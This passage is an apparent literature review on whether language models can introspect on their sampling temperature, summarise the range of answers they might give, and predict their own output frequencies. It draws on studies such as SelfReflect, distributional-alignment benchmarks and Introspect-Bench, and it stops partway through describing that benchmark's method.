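Temperature affects the whole distribution at once. The network gives each token *i* a raw score *u_i*, called a logit, and the sampling procedure converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

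This is the same as raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For the model that names an animal, if each name is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 means squaring the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum of 0.46 gives the first row below.

| Temperature | Cat | Bear | Bat | Entropy (bits) |
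|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.44 |

As the temperature grows without limit, all three answers approach one third.

A model could correctly identify its sampling temperature and still be unable to predict how much its answers to a given question vary, because temperature does not itself measure dispersion. For example, a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.999 at temperature 1 still gives that answer about 99% of the time at temperature 1.5.

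The sampler applies temperature after the network has computed its logits, so the setting can't affect the network's computation until the first sampled token is fed back as input. Unless the prompt mentions the temperature, a model can only infer it from text it has already sampled.

### A correct report of temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that such an inference can count as introspection. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state to the report.

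Comșa and Shanahan contrast two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model can't read aloud, and they conclude that it was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work, so they don't count this as introspection.

The second case is about temperature and uses the older Gemini 1.0 Pro because its outputs varied more with the setting. When asked directly to estimate its temperature, the model usually answered that it didn't have one, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body temperature. When the prompt stated that the model had a temperature, it gave a correct answer in the low-temperature example but no clear answer in the high-temperature one.

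In the prompt that worked, the model had to write a short sentence about elephants, then judge the temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", noted the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH".

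Comșa and Shanahan count these reports as introspective because each causal step is visible: the temperature affects the style of the sentence, the model reasons about the style, and that reasoning leads to the report. They present selected examples to clarify a concept and don't measure accuracy, but they say the model's judgment was not always right.

### Reports that follow the wording of the prompt

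Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They suspected that the models' answers reflected how creative the sentence was, which depends on many things besides temperature. To separate creativity from temperature, they asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, with three runs for each combination.

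All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

A second study compared models' judgments of their own sentences with other models' judgments of them, using the sentences generated at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Each model received one sentence and a description of the prompt that had produced it, then judged whether the temperature was high or low. The models that had written the sentences were no more accurate than the other models, and neither group did better than chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) overstates this result by summarizing it as evidence that an outside model can infer the temperature.

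The design made failure likely. A model that always answers "LOW" for factual sentences and "HIGH" for crazy ones will be right half the time if each kind includes equal numbers of low- and high-temperature sentences. The experiment also couldn't repeat the original case exactly, because the older Gemini models were no longer available, and temperature may be harder to detect in one short sentence from the newer ones. The results do show that models can easily be led to misreport their temperature, and they give no sign that a model has better information about its temperature than an outsider does.

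Text can contain information about its sampling temperature, though. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, estimates temperature by finding the value of *T* at which the total of the logits for the text's tokens matches the total expected from the model. Suppose the animal model gives 10 cats, 7 bears and 3 bats in 20 responses. Given its shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the best estimate is about 1.5. But a different model with shares of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 would be expected to give the same counts at temperature 1, so the responses alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. The word "crazy" in a prompt creates the same ambiguity, since it makes odd sentences probable even at a low temperature.

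Mikhaylovskiy generated texts of 200 tokens and found that, for most models, the estimated temperature was close to the true one when the logits came from the model that had generated the text. The estimate was unreliable at high temperatures and at very low ones, where different settings produce identical text. Logits from related models often worked nearly as well, but for some unrelated pairs the estimated and true temperatures were almost uncorrelated.

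A model might have an advantage when it reads its own text, because it computes its own probabilities for each token as it goes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports experiments in which researchers inserted a word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The results suggest that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 partly check such a word against their earlier predictions of the next token. A model that could combine these checks over a long passage might estimate its sampling temperature better than most outsiders. The elephant sentences were probably too short to test this.

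### Causal and cost-based definitions

The disagreement is partly about what introspection should mean. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman et al.) offers an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever. The lightweight definition would count this as introspection because the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

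They propose instead that introspection is a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could run with the same amount of computation or less. A model that inferred its temperature from a sentence it had just written would not be introspecting by this definition, because an outsider could prompt it and read the sentence using the same amount of computation. The definition would cover a model that reported a state an outsider could find only with a probe that required much more computation.

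Comșa and Shanahan can reply that people may not meet this standard either. Their definition follows some accounts of human introspection, in which people understand their own minds with the same "theory of mind" they use to understand others. The case for the cost-based definition is mainly practical. Introspection would be useful because it could replace outside evaluation, and a report can't do that if it merely repeats what an outside evaluator would conclude from the same text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* finds the cost-based definition more compelling because the causal one would count a model reading its own transcripts as introspection.

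Evidence of a causal link can also be misleading. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models rated their own emotion-like states with a number. Pushing the internal activations in the relevant direction changed the rating as expected, so the state affected the report. But asking for the rating disturbed the state, and the rating didn't track what the state had been before the question. Comșa and Shanahan require accuracy as well as causation, so the rating would not meet their definition as a report of the earlier state.

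The compute-based definition is hard to apply because nobody can test a model against every possible outside method. Singh and colleagues note that it requires more than an advantage over one particular external model. A single outside method that is equally reliable and uses no more compute would rule out introspection, so a model that beats ten methods within that compute limit might still fail to beat an eleventh.

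For dispersion, the choice of definition matters most when a model samples its own answers in private. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could generate several hidden answers, measure how similar they are, and report its uncertainty, and they would count this as introspection. If the animal model privately produced 20 answers and reported that 12 were "cat", it would be accurately reading text it had already written, but an outsider could draw the same 20 samples with the same amount of compute. A forecast from one query would take much less compute. Under the compute-based definition, the relevant comparison would be with other methods that use little compute, such as a small classifier that reads only the question.

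## Asking models to describe all the answers they might give

Predicting one letter of an answer, or the temperature used to generate it, requires little knowledge of the other answers a model might have given. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding task, in which a model writes one short passage listing all the answers it might give and how likely each one is. In their example, a model asked for the main city of France replies that it is 75% sure of Paris but that the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille. If this verbalized distribution were accurate, a reader could work out the model's consistency from it without drawing any samples.

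Earlier measures covered only the confidence attached to a single answer. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compares how firmly a model words an answer with how often its repeated samples contradict that answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the best current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of this measure, where 1 is perfect. A model that always sounded completely certain would score about 0.5, because the measure gives equal weight to every level of consistency.

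### A summary as informative as the samples

To score a passage that covers several answers, a researcher has to compare one text with a distribution over texts. Kirchhof and colleagues start by defining an ideal summary. Draw *N* answers from the model, write a summary *S* of them, and then draw one more answer, *B*. The summary is ideal if it gives as much information about *B* as the samples do:

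$$I(A_{1:N};\,B) = I(S;\,B)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. A summary made from the samples alone can't contain more information about *B* than they do, so if the two sides are equal, the summary has lost nothing useful. The paper proves that this is equivalent to:

$$p(B \mid A_{1:N}) = p(B \mid S)$$

Someone who has read only the summary should expect the same next answers, with the same probabilities, as someone who has read all the samples. The summary fails this test if it leaves out Toulouse, an answer the model gives, or adds Orléans, an answer it doesn't give.

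Nobody can compare these probabilities for every possible text, so the next step reduces the comparison to single words. Hide the *i*-th word of the new answer, *B_i*, and show the remaining words, *B_{-i}*. As long as no text has a probability of exactly zero, the previous condition holds if and only if the following holds for every answer and every position:

$$p(B_i \mid A_{1:N}, B_{-i}) = p(B_i \mid S, B_{-i})$$

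The proof works because changing one word at a time can turn any answer into any other of the same length. If the summary and the samples imply the same probabilities for every hidden word, they also imply the same ratio between the probabilities of any two answers. Since both sets of answer probabilities sum to 1, the two sets must be identical.

A second language model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, acts as the judge and estimates the word probabilities. It predicts each hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. The score is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two predictions, which measures how much probability would have to move to turn one into the other. Because any two different words count as equally far apart, this reduces to the total variation distance.

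In the paper's example, a summary gives Edmund Barton a 70% chance of having been Australia's first prime minister and mentions two alternatives. The judge completes the sentence "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." Given the summary, it assigns a probability of 0.70 to "Barton", 0.28 to "Deakin" and 0.01 to "Fisher". Given the samples instead, it assigns 0.78, 0.18 and 0.01. If the remaining probability, 0.01 with the summary and 0.03 with the samples, falls on one other word, the distance between the two distributions is half of 0.08 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.02, which is 0.10.

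The full score, where lower is better, averages such distances over 50 new answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset, skipping common words such as "the". The paper multiplies the scores by 1,000, so the example would count as 100.

Before comparing the two predictions, the researchers flatten them with a temperature of 5 so that synonyms receive some weight, which makes the score less sensitive to exact probabilities. If "Barton" and "Deakin" were the only possible words, flattening would shrink the distance in the example from about 0.10 to about 0.03. The proof also assumes that the summary depends only on the samples. A passage that a model writes without seeing any samples doesn't meet this condition, but the distance is still well defined.

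### Testing the score

The paper illustrates what affects the score with seven answers a model gave when asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics. Four named Wilhelm Röntgen, two named Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman together, and one named Henri Becquerel. Some also gave details about the prizewinning work.

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen only | 102 |
| Röntgen most likely, the others possible | 84 |
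| The same, plus Röntgen's discovery of X-rays | 78 |
| Becquerel most likely, the others possible | 92 |

Naming the missing answers improved the score by 18 points. Adding the detail about X-rays improved it by 6, almost as much as the 8 points lost by presenting the wrong answer as the most likely. The X-ray detail affects this score but would not affect semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning.

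Kirchhof and colleagues then tested the score on summaries whose quality they already knew. They sampled answers to 3,000 factual questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write good and bad summaries of the answers. The good summary scored better than one with altered facts 98.8% of the time, and better than one that left out some options or details 93.2% of the time. A language model asked to rate the summaries directly got the second comparison right only 47.3% of the time. Summaries that gave a percentage for each answer scored better than plain lists of the same answers in 80.1% of cases. Summaries written by people gave similar results.

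For multiple-choice questions, the researchers could calculate how far the percentages in a summary were from the sampled frequencies. The rank correlation between this distance and the score was 0.65 on individual questions, but when averaged over 1,000 questions, the two measures ranked the types of summary almost identically. The score is therefore better suited to comparing methods than to judging a single summary.

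In a third test, human raters saw ten responses from Microsoft's Phi-4 and chose the better of two summaries. The score's agreement with the majority choice, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69, close to the 0.72 between individual raters. Agreement was lowest, at 0.33, when raters chose between the model's ordinary answer and a summary it had written after reasoning but without samples. Raters also agreed less with each other on these pairs (0.45) than on most others. The paper's main result depends on this comparison, so a difference of a point or two between those methods is weak evidence that one is better.

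### Summaries with and without samples

The main experiment used 16 open models from 2024 and 2025, plus four models trained to reason. The questions came from three datasets of increasing difficulty: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. The baseline was the model's plain answer at temperature 0. In two other conditions, the model summarized the possible answers from a single query, either directly or after reasoning about the possibilities. In the last condition, it summarized 10 or 20 answers sampled from it.

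The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over the three datasets. The second column gives the share of questions to which the model always gave the same answer.

| Model | One answer only | Plain answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 96 | 99 | 101 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
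| Phi-4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

For Qwen2.5 72B, both kinds of single-query summary scored worse than the plain answer (94 and 96 against 91, where lower is better), while a summary of 20 samples scored 84. On a separate set of questions, the model's summaries of samples scored 88 and summaries written by people scored 90. The model can evidently write a good summary when it is given samples of its answers. Only the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, gained nothing from 20 samples.

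Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that no single-query method outperforms the plain answer. This holds for the larger models, but three of the smaller ones improved by about two points when they reasoned first. Sampling was also fairly fast in this experiment. Drawing 20 answers and summarizing them took 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for a summary after reasoning and 1.6 seconds for a plain answer.

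The plain answer is a strong baseline because it is the best possible summary when a model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5 72B did for 85% of TriviaQA questions but only 18% of SimpleQA questions. These easy cases do not seem to explain the whole result, because this model's single-query summaries also lost to the plain answer on SimpleQA, scoring 99 and 100 against 95 (lower is better).

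Five smaller models did score one to five points higher on SimpleQA by reasoning first than with their plain answers. Each model gave the same answer every time on at most 5% of the questions, so mentioning alternatives was nearly always worthwhile, even for a model that couldn't tell which questions called for it. Summarizing 20 samples brought a larger gain for four of the five.

Models trained to reason did no better. Qwen3 32B scored 96 with reasoning, against 93 for its plain answer, and Qwen3 8B scored 104 against 103. QwQ 32B and a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 105 and 108, against a plain-answer score of 96. The researchers wanted samples without reasoning, so for Qwen3 they sampled from the same model with its reasoning turned off. They couldn't turn it off in the other two models, so they sampled from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, the model from which both had been developed.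 Those two scores therefore measure how well a model predicts a related model's answers rather than its own.

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) is more favourable to reasoning, at least as a way to elicit a model's confidence. It attributes the success of semantic entropy to the extra tokens used to explore possible answers, and suggests that a long chain of thought can serve a similar purpose. But a model can state its confidence in one answer without being able to predict what its other answers would be.

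### What the summaries got wrong

To find out why the summaries failed, Kirchhof and colleagues examined those that Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning. For 500 questions from each dataset, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify whether the summary named one answer or several, and whether the samples essentially agreed.

| | Summary names one answer | Summary names several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
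| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

The most common error was to list alternatives that the model almost never gives. Asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, the model answered 1988 in all ten samples shown in the paper, but its summary also listed 1986 as possible. In another case, the model gave either the A65 or the A59 in its samples as the road through Preston and Harrogate, but wrote in its summary that no such road exists.

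The paper describes the summary's apparent certainty as nearly independent of the samples, but the table shows a weak relationship. Summaries named several answers for 67% of the questions on which the samples agreed and 85% of those on which they differed. The corresponding figures were 58% and 81% on TriviaQA and 71% and 80% on Natural Questions, but the gap was slightly reversed on SimpleQA, at 91% and 88%. Part of the overall relationship therefore comes from differences between the datasets, because on harder ones the samples vary more and the summaries also mention more alternatives. A learned correlate of disagreement between samples, such as how obscure a question looks, could produce this pattern.

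A summary can also be right about how much the answers vary but wrong about what they are. When asked for the founding date of the Colombian municipality of Valdivia, the model gave ten different dates in ten samples, ranging from 1616 to 1886. Its summary also expressed uncertainty, but it gave two dates in 1679, a year that appears in none of the samples.

The wording of the prompts may partly explain this. The instruction was to summarize "all possible answers to this question", with no mention of the model's own answers. A model could follow it by listing answers that might be correct, without predicting what it would say itself. The summaries were somewhat useful as lists of this kind. On Natural Questions, 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning contained the correct answer, compared with 71.3% of the plain answers. A prompt such as "What would you say if I asked you this 50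 times?" would test self-prediction more directly.

### Training a model to write the summaries

Training might overcome this ambiguity, because the training examples define what a summary should match. Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, with reasoning turned off, on 10,000 summaries of sampled answers. During training, the model was given only the question and had to produce the summary. The table gives its scores before training and after 5 and 20 passes through the examples.

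| Training questions | Test questions | Before | 5 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Same as in training | 93 | 90 | 87 |
| Natural Questions | New Natural Questions | 94 | 92 | 93 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| TriviaQA | Same as in training | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | New TriviaQA | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 94 | 92 | 94 |

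Scores kept improving on the training questions but not on new ones, which suggests that the model was memorizing individual summaries. After five passes, scores on new questions from Natural Questions rose by two points, but this happened whichever dataset the model had trained on, and most of the gain disappeared with further training. A general change in style could explain it. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another. They used the summaries as the preferred responses and plain answers as the rejected ones, and scores stayed about the same or got worse.

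This is a negative result for one small model and two training methods. The models that Binder and colleagues fine-tuned did generalize to new tasks, but they only had to predict one property of one answer. Here, each example contained several answers, their relative likelihoods and supporting details, and the model learned by imitating the exact words.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and is rewarded for good ones, so it doesn't need examples to imitate. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a Qwen3 8B model to reason and then write three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. On a medical diagnosis dataset, the model's confidence in its first answers differed from the accuracy of those answers by about 0.01 on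 average.

But this reward depends on which answers are correct, not on how often the model would give them, and Puri and colleagues didn't compare the lists with repeated samples from the same model. On one set of questions with missing background information, the list included the correct answer less than 30% of the time, yet the three confidences still tended to sum to 1. They were far too high as probabilities of being correct, though they could be reasonable as answer frequencies if the model rarely gave a fourth answer.

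Reinforcement learning can also improve self-prediction. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* reports that this training helped models from three families predict their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer. There was some transfer to new tasks, but it was unclear whether the gains came from privileged access. Other researchers have trained models to state how consistent their answers are, which is easier than training them to summarise all the answers they might give.

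### Wording, probabilities and missing information

Some of the gap between the plain answers and the summaries may come from wording. The plain answer and the samples respond to the same prompt, so they tend to share phrasing and level of detail, while a single-query summary responds to a different prompt. Gemma 3 27B always gave the same answer to 93% of the TriviaQA questions. For nearly all of those questions, its plain answer would have been a perfect summary, but its summaries after reasoning scored 104, compared with 91 for its plain answers. Across the three datasets, those summaries averaged 192 characters and its plain answers 38. Invented alternatives and unnecessary detail could both have contributed to the difference in scores, and the score doesn't separate them.

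The score also has no natural scale. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that a value such as 91 means little without baselines, and that pasting 50 sampled answers together would probably score extremely well without being a useful summary. A clearer test of self-prediction would group answers by meaning and compare each group's stated probability with its sampled frequency. The researchers made this comparison when they validated the score on multiple-choice questions, but they used summaries constructed for the purpose instead of the models' own forecasts.

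A model that clearly fails such a test might still have the information in its network. It might represent how uncertain it is without being able to put this into words, and researchers have trained probes that predict semantic entropy from internal activations. Alternatively, the network might not work out its less common answers until sampling produces a first word that leads to one of them. Then a probe might still detect that the answers will vary, but neither the probe nor the model could list them from a single query.

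## When the distribution a model writes down differs from the one it samples

The models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested had to think of alternative answers before estimating how likely each one was. A coin flip or a multiple-choice survey question removes this step because the prompt supplies the options. Researchers can ask a model for the probability of each option, then ask it many times to choose one, and compare the two distributions. They often differ widely. But most of these experiments asked models about a coin or a population rather than about their own answers, so the results are limited evidence about self-prediction.

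### Survey opinions

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) made this comparison for survey opinions in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, how groups such as Democrats or women would answer multiple-choice questions. Each model gave its estimate both as percentages and as a list of 30 simulated answers. The researchers also recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters as its next token, which are the frequencies its answers would approach if it were asked for a single answer many times.

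The average total variation distance from the real survey results was 0.229 for GPT-4's percentages, 0.278 for its lists and 0.550 for its next-token probabilities. Assuming every option is equally popular would have given a distance of 0.363, so the next-token probabilities were worse than an uninformed guess. Some of the error in the lists was unavoidable, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

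Written and next-token distributions can also differ in which answer is most common. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) had three open models predict how particular groups would answer the World Values Survey, and the top answers differed on 37% of questions. The written distributions were slightly more spread out than the real responses, while the next-token distributions were much more concentrated. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that general-purpose models tend to underestimate the diversity of human responses, although they predict the average response better than models trained specifically on behavioural data.

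### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues found a similar gap in a survey experiment with GPT-4o and studied it more closely with five artificial tasks. Each task's prompt gives a target distribution, such as option A with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3.

To measure what the model "does", they made 200 separate calls at temperature 1, asking for one outcome in each, and computed the total variation distance between the results and the target. To measure what it "knows", they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, either as a list of 20 outcomes or as a set of probabilities. The table gives GPT-4o's distance from the target on each task.

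| Target distribution | Single answers | List of 20 | Written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers, equally likely | 0.743 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.035 |

The single-answer scores in the last three rows are what a model would get by always choosing the same top option. The written probabilities were essentially exact. The researchers scored them by using ordinary software to draw 200 outcomes from them, a procedure that would give even a perfect distribution a score of about 0.04 on average.

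Seven changes to the prompt did little to improve the single answers. They included naming the bias, showing the model 20 examples that matched the target, and telling it to reason step by step. One prompt told the model how often it had given each answer in earlier runs. This was not enough for the model to correct its frequencies, and the average distance fell only from 0.52 to 0.47.

The researchers repeated the tests on five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single answers missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, while the lists never missed by more than 0.05. Newer models still have this problem. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Without help, none could reliably choose an option with a stated probability, but they came close when they could call an external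 random number generator.

### Why describing is easier

In the artificial tasks, the model can describe the target distribution by restating the prompt. Jang and colleagues accept that describing is easier than sampling, and regard this as the point of the comparison, because researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents usually rely on sampling.

To split separate calls 70/30, the network must give the two options next-token probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so their logits must differ by 0.85. GPT-4o's logits differed by 14.75, which makes the second option about 2.5 million times less likely than the first. A temperature of about 17 would produce the 70/30 split, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. When the prompt didn't mention any probabilities, the logits differed by only 6.5, so stating the target made the model's choice more one-sided.

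Reasoning doesn't solve the problem if the model has to make up its own random numbers. In one prompt, GPT-4o had to invent a number between 0 and 1 and use it to select an outcome. For the 70/30 target, a number below 0.7 meant the first option. The numbers it invented ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it followed the rule correctly and still chose the first option all 200 times.

A list is easier because the earlier outcomes are in the model's context, so it can balance them with the next one. Lists of one item had errors as large as those for single answers. With two items the errors fell by about half or more on most tasks, and with 20 they nearly disappeared. But the lists weren't random, since ten lists for the same task had almost the same order, and the coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes similar behaviour when models gave two answers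 in one response: the second seemed to compensate for the first.

A list written in one response is not a set of independent samples, because each item depends on the ones before it, whereas separate calls share no memory. For example, a model could write a list of ten heads and ten tails but always start with heads, so it would say "heads" in every separate call.

Post-training seems to cause much of the failure. On the same five targets, the average distance for single answers rose from 0.19 in the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.34 in its instruction-tuned version, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. Further pretraining on code, without instruction tuning, did not make Qwen2.5 worse. In all 15 pairs of models that *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) could compare, the tuned version chose numbers less uniformly. Jang and colleagues point out that if training rewards only a single preferred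 answer, a model does best by repeating that answer every time.

### Written and sampled travel choices

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) shows a gap between the written and sampled distributions in a task where the prompt doesn't give the probabilities. Llama 3.3 70B played a traveller leaving from Indianapolis, with 300 US airports to choose from. In one condition, the model wrote out its travel plans with a probability for each destination. In the other, it named one destination in each of 300 separate calls.

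The researchers compared the two distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q*, let *M* be their average, so that each destination's probability in *M* is halfway between its probabilities in *P* and *Q*. The divergence is:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

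| Temperature | Destinations in written distributions | Destinations in 300 single choices | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 34 | 2 | 0.61 |

At the lower temperature, the model named Chicago's O'Hare airport every time. At the higher one, it named O'Hare 97% of the time and Midway, also in Chicago, 3%. If every choice is O'Hare, a divergence of 0.64 means that the written distribution gives O'Hare a probability of about 18%.

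These results don't necessarily contradict each other. For the written distribution, the model was asked about travel over the next 12 months, while for the single answers it was asked for one destination. Someone who expects to take 18% of their trips to Chicago, more than to any other city, could reasonably answer "Chicago" every time they are asked for one destination. The written distribution would then describe a year of trips, and each single answer would be the most common destination.

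### Two questions about a coin

Suppose a model outputs "heads" nine times in ten when asked to flip a fair coin, but writes 50/50 when asked for the probabilities of heads and tails. That answer is correct for the coin, but it doesn't show whether the model can predict its own outputs. To test that, one could ask, "If you were asked 100 times to flip a coin, how often would you say heads?" The correct answer is about 90. If the model answers 50, it has failed to predict its own outputs, with a total variation distance of 0.4 between the predicted and actual distributions.

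Suppose a second model outputs "heads" in half of its flips and also writes 50/50 for a fair coin. Its written distribution matches its samples, but this doesn't show that it can predict its own behaviour. The first model also wrote 50/50, so the second could have given that answer without any information about its own behaviour.

The first model resembles GPT-4o, which answered "heads" in 85% of 200 calls when Jang and colleagues asked for a random coin flip. In their main tasks, they asked it to describe a target given in the prompt. Their survey question was about the public, and the travel prompt was about an imagined traveller's plans. None of the written answers was a forecast of the model's own choices, so comparing them with the samples does not test whether the model can predict itself.

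The same applies to written distributions that express confidence. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models to divide 100% among the possible answers to a question according to how likely each was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, this reduced GPT-4.1's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 26 percentage points, when it rated only one answer, to about 14.

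After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's single answers moved away from the stated targets, but its lists stayed close to them, as the prompt required. The lists were within 0.17 of the target on every task before tuning and within 0.10 after it. If the lists had been forecasts of the model's own answers, they should have moved with those answers.

Two models can write different distributions even when neither is predicting its own output. Huang, Diggans and colleagues compared the written travel plans of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B for 20 imagined travellers, and the top destination was the same for only 30% of them. The distributions evidently depend on the model, but they still describe where the traveller would fly rather than what the model would output.

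### Asking for the model's own frequencies

None of these coin, survey and travel experiments asked a model to predict how often it would give each answer. Choosing random numbers would be a good task for such a test, because a uniform choice from 1 to 100 gives each number a probability of 1%, but models differ in which numbers they choose and how often. In 200 calls each, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 every time, and GPT-5.4 chose its favourite, 73, only 11% of the time. The definition of a uniform distribution would not be enough for a model to predict its favourite number and how often it would choose it.

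A model might still rely on general knowledge about AI models, especially for a smaller range. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* found that 7 was the most common choice from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and test condition, so guessing 7 as the favourite would be right in most cases. The range from 1 to 100 is more informative because the favourites vary more.

The question would also have to specify the exact prompt. In one of Foster's games, Google's Gemma 4 31B chose whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts, each option received 50% of the choices overall. A 50/50 forecast would have been right for the whole set of prompts but wrong for every individual prompt. Jang and colleagues made use of this sensitivity by varying the order and wording of survey questions, which reduced the distance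 between Qwen3-8B's simulated responses and its own description of public opinion from 0.507 to 0.291. The distance fell because the samples changed, and the description was no better as a forecast than before.

Studies of other tasks do ask models directly about their own frequencies. Blandfort and Pawar described a situation and asked in how many of "100 situations like this" the model would take a particular action. Naphade and colleagues gave models an ethical dilemma with two possible actions and asked what probabilities their "future self" would assign to each after reasoning step by step. They told the models to consider their own biases and tendencies, so they were asking for a self-prediction rather than the right answer to the dilemma.

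## Predicting the choice a model will reach after reasoning

Naphade and colleagues gave models ethical dilemmas from Introspect-Bench, a set of four tests released in March 2026. Each dilemma has two possible actions, A and B, and the model must forecast its eventual probabilities for them without reasoning first.

### How the researchers chose the dilemmas

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 750 dilemmas, one for each combination of six moral conflicts (such as loyalty against truth), five relationships, five settings and five complications. To find the controversial ones, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each state their probabilities for A and B five times for each dilemma. They averaged each model's replies, computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the three averages, and kept the 196 dilemmas for which this divergence exceeded 0.2.

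If the three models gave action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the divergence would be 0.36 bits and the filter would keep the dilemma. If all three gave action A a probability of 0.5, the divergence would be zero and the filter would remove it. The filter therefore selects for disagreement between models rather than uncertainty within one, and a model may strongly favor one action in most of the remaining dilemmas.

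### Three sets of probabilities

For each dilemma, the researchers compare three distributions over A and B:

- The reasoned distribution, *p*. The model reasons in writing and then states a probability for each action. The researchers average these probabilities over ten runs.
- The forecast, *p′*. The prompt announces that the model will soon have to solve the dilemma step by step, tells it not to do so yet, and asks what probabilities its "future self" will output. The reply may contain only the two numbers. This is also an average of ten runs.
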